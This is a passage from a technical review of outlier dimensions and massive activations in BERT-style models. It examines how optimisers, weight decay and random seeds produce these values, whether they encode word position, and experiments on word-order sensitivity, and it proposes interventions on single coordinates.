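None of these mechanisms explains why dimension 308 in particular is large. McClendon and colleagues found that which dimension becomes large depends on the random seed. With the same architecture and data, the largest massive activation in their 51-million-parameter model was at dimension 207 with one seed and 263 with another. Three Pythia-410m models trained with different seeds had no dimension in common among their top three. Other researchers' results from retraining BERT and RoBERTa agree with this.

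Weight decay, which shrinks every affected weight by a small fraction at each step, helps to determine how large the winners become. If u is Adam's rescaled gradient and λ is the strength of the decay, the update is

w ← w − η(u + λw)

A weight keeps growing only while the push from u exceeds the weight decay λw. In Pythia-410m, λ was 0.01, but the raw gradients pushed the weights behind the large activations with a relative strength of about 0.0001. Adam's rescaling made the push strong enough to overcome the decay. Adam therefore helps sustain these activations as well as concentrate them.

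McClendon and colleagues also varied λ from 0.05 to 0.4 in the smaller model. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved it. With no decay, the activation was still growing when the experiment ended.

Many training programs exempt LayerNorm's parameters from weight decay. Bondarenko and colleagues found that γ had no weight decay by default in OPT-125m. When they applied it to γ, the largest value fell from 340 to 88, but the kurtosis didn't fall, so the outliers were as extreme as before relative to the other values.

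Google's training code for BERT also appears to exempt LayerNorm's parameters from weight decay. If so, decay didn't oppose the growth of a large β, though it would have opposed a weight matrix producing the same constant. The exemption probably isn't the main cause of the large values, because decay would have had a limited effect. With a decay coefficient of 0.01 and BERT's learning rate, which fell steadily to zero after warm-up, decay alone would shrink a parameter by only about 40% over all of training.

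### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Some of these results concern outlier dimensions, which are large at nearly every token, and others concern massive activations. Qiu and colleagues distinguish the two in left-to-right models, calling outlier dimensions "residual sinks", but write that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations.

Some evidence supports that view. Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned uncased BERT-base on MNLI, then counted values more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. Over 97% of these values were at [SEP], full stops or commas. They occurred in only seven dimensions, mostly 180 and 720, but also including 308 and 381.

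The kurtosis of 3,076 in the retrained BERT also supports this. If every token had the same large value in one dimension and zeros in the other 767, the kurtosis would be only about 766. The largest values must therefore have been much larger at some tokens than at others.

But a single dimension can show both patterns. In Qwen3-235B, a large left-to-right model, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens. A strict threshold detects only the extreme value at the first token. Luo and colleagues could detect dimensions that are large at most tokens because they recorded which dimension had the minimum or maximum value at each token. BERT probably has dimensions that are large at almost every token and much larger at separators and punctuation.

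The two kinds respond differently to changes in the model. Qiu and colleagues found that replacing softmax attention with linear attention, which has no such normalisation, eliminated massive activations but left the residual sinks. GPT-OSS, which has a learned alternative to attending to a real token, also has residual sinks but no massive activations. This limits what each result can say about BERT:

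| Result | Kind of extreme value | What carries over to BERT's outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Adam concentrates size on single coordinates | Either kind | Probably applies, but no one has trained BERT with both optimisers |
| Altered attention shrinks the largest values | Mostly peaks at a few tokens | Direct evidence about BERT's peaks; the effect on γ and β is unknown |
| Large values rescale the others | Large at most tokens | The arithmetic applies, but its use in BERT is untested |
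| The seed determines the dimension | Massive activations | Retrained BERT models show the same thing |
| Peak size varies as 1/√λ | Massive activations | The exact relationship may not hold |

### Whether these accounts compete with the positional one

The optimiser account is mostly compatible with the outliers encoding position. If BERT needs a strong signal to mark the first position, Adam could explain why that signal sits on one coordinate instead of spreading over many, and the random seed could explain why that coordinate is 557 in one model and 308 in another. The normalisation account is also compatible with position encoding, since a coordinate that controls the strength of the others could have a different value at the first position.

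Attention is a plausible competing explanation for why BERT needs large values. In the layers that Bondarenko and colleagues examined, the peaks follow [SEP] and punctuation, which can occur at almost any position in the input. Attention might also explain why Luo and colleagues found no outlier without position embeddings, because a model that can barely use context may have few specialised heads to switch off. The claim about specialised heads is a guess, but it would fit both experiments.

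A position probe on the BERT trained with clipped softmax would help decide between these accounts. Bondarenko and colleagues published their code, so others could retrain the model, check its LayerNorm parameters and run the probe on centred hidden states. If the outlier dimensions were gone and the probe still did as well as on an ordinary BERT, BERT wouldn't need those dimensions to represent position. If accuracy fell, the positional account would have much better support than it has now.

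## Tests of what BERT has learned about word order

The outlier studies measure positions, tokens and training, but none tests whether BERT can tell from word order who did what to whom. Other studies have tested word order directly by shuffling text, moving sentences to different positions or swapping subjects with objects. They mostly ignored the outliers, but their results limit what an extreme value in one dimension could show about word order.

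### Pre-training on shuffled text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pre-trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words in every sentence so that none kept its place. After fine-tuning on natural text, the model scored on average only 3.3 points lower, on the tasks measured by accuracy, than one pre-trained on natural text. They concluded that masked language models succeed mainly by learning which words occur together.

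Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied with further tests of the same models. In the table, the first three rows come from the original study and the other four from the reply:

| Test | Natural text | Shuffled text | Natural text, no position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases with swapped words) | 94.5% | 89.7% | 57.2% |
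| Singular or plural verb, without fine-tuning | 91.2% | 59.0% | Not reported |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension, F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 62.9% | 55.7% | 52.7% |
| Probe: which of two words comes first | 81.5% | 66.0% | 50.4% |
| Probe: slot number (R²) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The verb test is the most revealing because it involves no fine-tuning, during which the model could learn word order. The test masks a verb separated from its subject by another noun, and compares the probabilities of the singular and plural forms. Guessing gives 50%, so the shuffled model's score shows that it had learned little about agreement. Its high scores on MNLI and PAWS must then mean that those tasks need little knowledge of word order, or that the model can learn it during fine-tuning.

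Ravishankar and colleagues also found that the shuffling had left some order in the data. Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in order. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

Sentence length provides a subtler clue, because high slot numbers occur only in long sentences, which use somewhat different words from short ones. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with small models trained on randomly drawn tokens. The position embeddings showed a pattern when short and long sentences had different word frequencies, but not when all sentences had the same frequencies. Training can thus give position embeddings a clear structure even when the text has no word order.

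The two probes in the table are weaker evidence about word order than the reply suggests. The researchers ran natural sentences through the frozen models, so each word's vector could still contain its slot number. A linear classifier given two such vectors can find which word comes first by subtracting one slot number from the other, even if the model has learned nothing about natural sentences. The slot probe did nearly as well on the shuffled model as on the normal one, so a successful position probe, such as the one Luo and colleagues trained, doesn't show that a model has learned word order.

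Sinha, Jia and colleagues released their models, so anyone could check the ones trained on shuffled text for outlier dimensions. Those models have position embeddings and learned to use context, but saw almost no natural word order. If they have ordinary outliers, then outliers can form without a model learning natural word order. This test would avoid the main problem with the RoBERTa trained without position embeddings, which is that it could hardly use context.

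### Slots, distances and shifted sentences

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, examined the position embeddings themselves. They trained a linear regression to predict the slot number from an embedding and a logistic regression to predict which of two embeddings belonged to the later slot:

| Position embeddings | Average error in slot number | Pairs in the wrong order |
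|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.1 | 19.7% |
| RoBERTa | 6.1 | 7.2% |
| GPT-2 | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| Fixed sine and cosine vectors | 0.0 | 5.1% |

Always guessing the middle slot would give an average error of 128, so BERT's embeddings contain some information about where slots lie in the sequence, but much less than GPT-2's.

This seems to contradict the near-perfect position probes on BERT's lower layers, but the tests ask for different things. Luo's probe had a separate class for each slot and saw examples of the slots in training, so it could learn an unrelated pattern for each. Wang and Chen tested their regression on slots that it had not seen. It could succeed only if the embeddings formed something like a scale, with slot 50 between slots 49 and 51. BERT's embeddings identify slots well but arrange them poorly, at least for a linear model. (The regression also had only about 410 training examples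 with 768 numbers each, so noise in the embeddings could have increased the error.)

Wang and Chen gave up on predicting the distance between two positions with linear regression because it was too hard. It would be hard even with the exact position numbers, because a linear function that correctly gave 3 for both (2, 5) and (5, 2) would also give 3 for their midpoint, (3.5, 3.5), where the true distance is 0. Attention doesn't have this limitation because it multiplies two vectors. In BERT, Wang and Chen found that nearby positions have similar embeddings, which a head could use to attend to neighbours. They found no clear pattern over long distances, and a visible break at position 128, the maximum sequence length in BERT's first stage of training.

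Another way to test for relative distance is to move a whole sentence. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* by adding a constant to every word's slot number, which leaves the distances between words unchanged. They then tested whether each model still assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. GPT-2, OPT and BART got much worse. RoBERTa largely kept its accuracy for shifts of up to 300 slots, so it can apply much of its grammar wherever a sentence starts. It could have learned this from its training data, which packs several sentences into each input.

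Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues had to keep the start token in its usual position to get these results. Performance was poor when they shifted it with the rest of the sentence, and leaving it in place improved performance significantly. The outliers may explain why. RoBERTa's position embeddings have extreme values at dimensions 77 and 588 in the positions of ordinary tokens, but not in the start token's position. Shifted words therefore still get extreme values, as they did in training, but a shifted start token gets extreme values that it never had in training. However, putting the start token in an unfamiliar position could also do harm through many other dimensions, and the experiment doesn't separate those effects from the effect of the outliers.

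### Encoder studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these tests to more languages and finer kinds of shuffling. Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, trained 21 RoBERTa-base models, one for each combination of seven languages and three position schemes (absolute, relative and none). Even in Basque, which has very flexible word order, the model without position encodings scored 40 points lower on parsing than the model with relative encodings. Removing position encodings hurt topic classification much less.

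They also trained a probe to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. For most languages, it did no better than guessing on the models without position encodings. But it also failed on the English and Hebrew models with absolute positions, whose training had not converged. A model can have position embeddings and still not learn to use word order, so the presence of the embeddings, or an extreme value in them, is not enough evidence that it does.

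Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested multilingual BERT without any further training. They masked one word per sentence, rearranged the sentence and checked whether the model still predicted the word:

| Language | Original | All words shuffled | Only content words shuffled | Words swapped with their dependents |
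|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| German | 14.3% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Russian | 27.6% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| Chinese | 44.3% | 2.3% | 22.3% | 13.3% |

For the last column, the researchers swapped grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the order of such words matters especially in English. However, these swaps moved 46% of the English words, while shuffling the content words moved only 16%, so the larger drop could come from moving more words. All the rearrangements also produce text unlike anything in the training data.

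The collapse after full shuffling is much larger than the drop Allyson Ettinger found in an earlier test of BERT. *Out of Order* (2020) reports that shuffling the context in Ettinger's test reduced word-prediction accuracy by a factor of 1.3 to 2. The size of the effect evidently depends on the sentences and the scoring, but both tests show that pre-trained BERT models rely on word order to predict words.

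Multilingual BERT has outlying LayerNorm parameters, but *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* found no major outlier in its average hidden states. A model can therefore depend heavily on word order even if no dimension has an unusual average value.

Outliers can also distort measurements of order sensitivity. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) shuffles text in blocks of eight, four or two words, or word by word, and compares the average hidden states before and after. In BERT, their cosine similarity falls from 0.890 with blocks of eight to 0.724 with single words. RoBERTa's averages change less. According to the paper, the result depends on how one combines the tokens.

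RoBERTa's two outlier dimensions, 77 and 588, may partly explain why sentence similarity stays high when words are reordered. They contribute most of the cosine similarity between tokens in at least one middle layer. Averaging over a sentence preserves values that are large at every token, while other values partly cancel. If these two nearly constant dimensions dominate the sentence similarity, it will stay high even when the other 766 change a lot. Recalculating it without them would show how much order sensitivity they hide.

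### Two sentences that fill the same slots

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words and fill the same slots:

| | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | [CLS] | the | dog | bit | the | man | [SEP] |
| Sentence B | [CLS] | the | man | bit | the | dog | [SEP] |
| Marker for the first slot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

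A signal that depends only on the slot number has the same seven values in both sentences, however precise it is. The sentences differ in which words are in which slots. *Dog* is in slot 2 in sentence A and slot 5 in sentence B. BERT receives this pairing of words and slots in its input, but its layers still have to use it.

Attention can use position to distinguish "the dog bit the man" (sentence A) from "the man bit the dog" (sentence B). Suppose a head at *bit* gives 90% of its attention to slot 2, just before the verb, and 10% to slot 5, and that its value is 1 for *dog* and −1 for *man*. The output at *bit* is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 in sentence A and −0.8 in sentence B. Later layers can use the sign to determine which noun comes before the verb. If the head attended equally to both nouns regardless of position, the output would be 0 in both sentences.

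A marker for the first slot isn't enough to distinguish the two sentences. If BERT had only that marker and treated slots 1 to 6 alike, it would process the words in those slots as a bag of words, and *dog* would have the same hidden state in both sentences.

BERT distinguishes sentences that contain the same words in a different order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained small classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the hidden states of uncased BERT-base. They then tested the classifiers on sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the classifiers were highly accurate on both the original and the swapped sentences.

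When Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled words locally, moving none by more than two positions, classifiers trained on the scrambled text did little better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles. BERT must therefore have been using the exact word order in the normal sentences, not just each word's approximate position.

In the early layers, the classifiers relied mostly on a word's usual role, so they took *chef* for a subject wherever it stood. Information about unexpected roles built up over the first half of the network. By contrast, *Open Sesame* (2019) found that BERT discards much of its positional information between layers 3 and 4, possibly in favour of information about sentence structure. The layers where a probe can best recover a word's position therefore differ from those where BERT best represents who did what.

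### From an extreme value to word order

An argument from "dimension 557 is extreme" to "BERT knows word order" needs four further claims, and each requires its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | What exists for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The dimension varies with position | Its average at each slot, over texts cut at random points so that all slots get a similar mix of words | An extreme position embedding for slot 0; no published averages for the other slots |
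| A probe can recover position from that variation | A probe with an intercept, trained on centred values of this dimension alone | A probe on all 768 dimensions, without an intercept |
| Later layers use the variation | Worse predictions after removing the variation but keeping the dimension's mean | Ablations that also remove the mean |
| The layers use it for order | More damage to predictions that depend on order than to others, with slot 0 left alone | No direct test |

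Being able to recover a property from BERT's hidden states doesn't guarantee that BERT uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) demonstrates this by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how much word prediction suffers. For unmasked input, a probe could recover a word's part of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing that information did the most harm in layer 11, where prediction accuracy fell by 41 points. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests two methods that remove a property from BERT in a more targeted way, either of which could be applied to position.

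The last claim is the hardest to establish, because a model that has lost word order makes similar mistakes to one that has lost context in general. When Puccetti and colleagues removed dimension 381 from the uncased model, it predicted nouns and punctuation more often. When they removed both outlier dimensions, it predicted an adjective for only 35% of masked adjectives. Choosing the right part of speech depends on word order, but also on recognising the neighbouring words.

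### Whether a marker for the first slot counts

The extreme value in the embedding for slot 0 is positional because BERT adds it to whatever token occupies that slot, and it would stay there if [CLS] moved. It could also be useful. A head that attends to the previous token has none to attend to at the first slot, so a model that uses neighbouring tokens has a reason to treat that slot differently. RoBERTa has trouble when its start token is displaced, which suggests that encoders do rely on a fixed beginning. On this view, BERT has learned one small fact about position, which it represents with a large value at one dimension.

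The opposing view is that the marker was unnecessary, because [CLS] always fills slot 0 and already identifies the start. Training also gives no reason to treat the value as knowledge about the slot in particular. BERT adds the [CLS] token embedding to the embedding for slot 0, so both receive the same gradient through the input. They can end up different only because they start from different random values and because BERT also uses token embeddings to score its predictions, which gives the [CLS] embedding a second gradient. An extreme value in the position embedding could therefore be a response to anything [CLS] does, such as receiving attention that a head doesn't use elsewhere.

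The argument for the by-product view is stronger on word order. Even if the marker is real positional knowledge, it is the same in "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". Dimension 557 can help distinguish the two sentences only if it also differs between slots 2 and 5, where the nouns are, and the extreme value at slot 0 is not evidence that it does.

### An intervention on one coordinate

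A test could measure this difference directly, using two sentences with the same words: "The author of the books [MASK] famous" and "The books of the author [MASK] famous". BERT should prefer *is* in the first and *are* in the second. The nouns are in positions 2 and 5 in both sentences. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of *are* to the probability of *is*.

Swapping the complete position embeddings of the two nouns turns the first sentence into the second, as far as BERT's computations are concerned, because the network receives exactly the same combinations of words and positions. Swapping only the values at dimension 557 changes one coordinate of that difference. The dimension's share of the effect is

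share = (L with one dimension swapped − L originally) / (L with all dimensions swapped − L originally)

If L is −4 originally, 3 after the full swap and −3.9 after swapping only dimension 557, that dimension's share of the change is 0.1/7, or about 1.4%. An even split among 768 dimensions would give each 0.13%, so dimension 557's role would be unusually large but still small. The test would average over many such pairs and repeat the swap for every other dimension. The shares need not add up to 100%, because dimensions interact. Swapping the other 767 dimensions and leaving 557 alone would show whether they can produce the change without it.

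This tests the input, but a later layer could put position information into dimension 557 even if the embedding had little there. Song and Zhong provide a way to isolate it. They write the hidden state for text c at position p as

h(c,p) = μ + pos(p) + ctx(c) + resid(c,p)

where μ is the overall mean, pos(p) is the average deviation at that position, ctx(c) is the average deviation for that text, and resid(c,p) is the rest. The intervention would exchange pos(2) and pos(5) at dimension 557 in one layer, then let the remaining layers run as usual. It keeps μ, which avoids the damage from setting the dimension to zero. It would miss any positional signal that depends on the particular words, since that falls under resid(c,p).

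The first slot needs a separate test. One would replace the value at dimension 557 in its position embedding with the average for the other slots, then compare how much worse BERT gets at predicting the verb in the *is* and *are* sentences and at predicting words that are easy to guess from the topic alone. If both kinds of prediction worsen equally, that would suggest that the marker supports something general, such as attention. If mainly the verb predictions worsen, that would be the first good evidence that the marker helps with order.

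None of these interventions appears to have been published. In the closest test, which was preliminary, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions in the input embeddings without significantly harming the model. This makes it unlikely that dimensions 308 and 381 carry a large share of the position information at the input of the uncased model. But they didn't measure order-sensitive predictions separately, and the result doesn't cover dimension 557 in the cased model or position information that arises in later layers.
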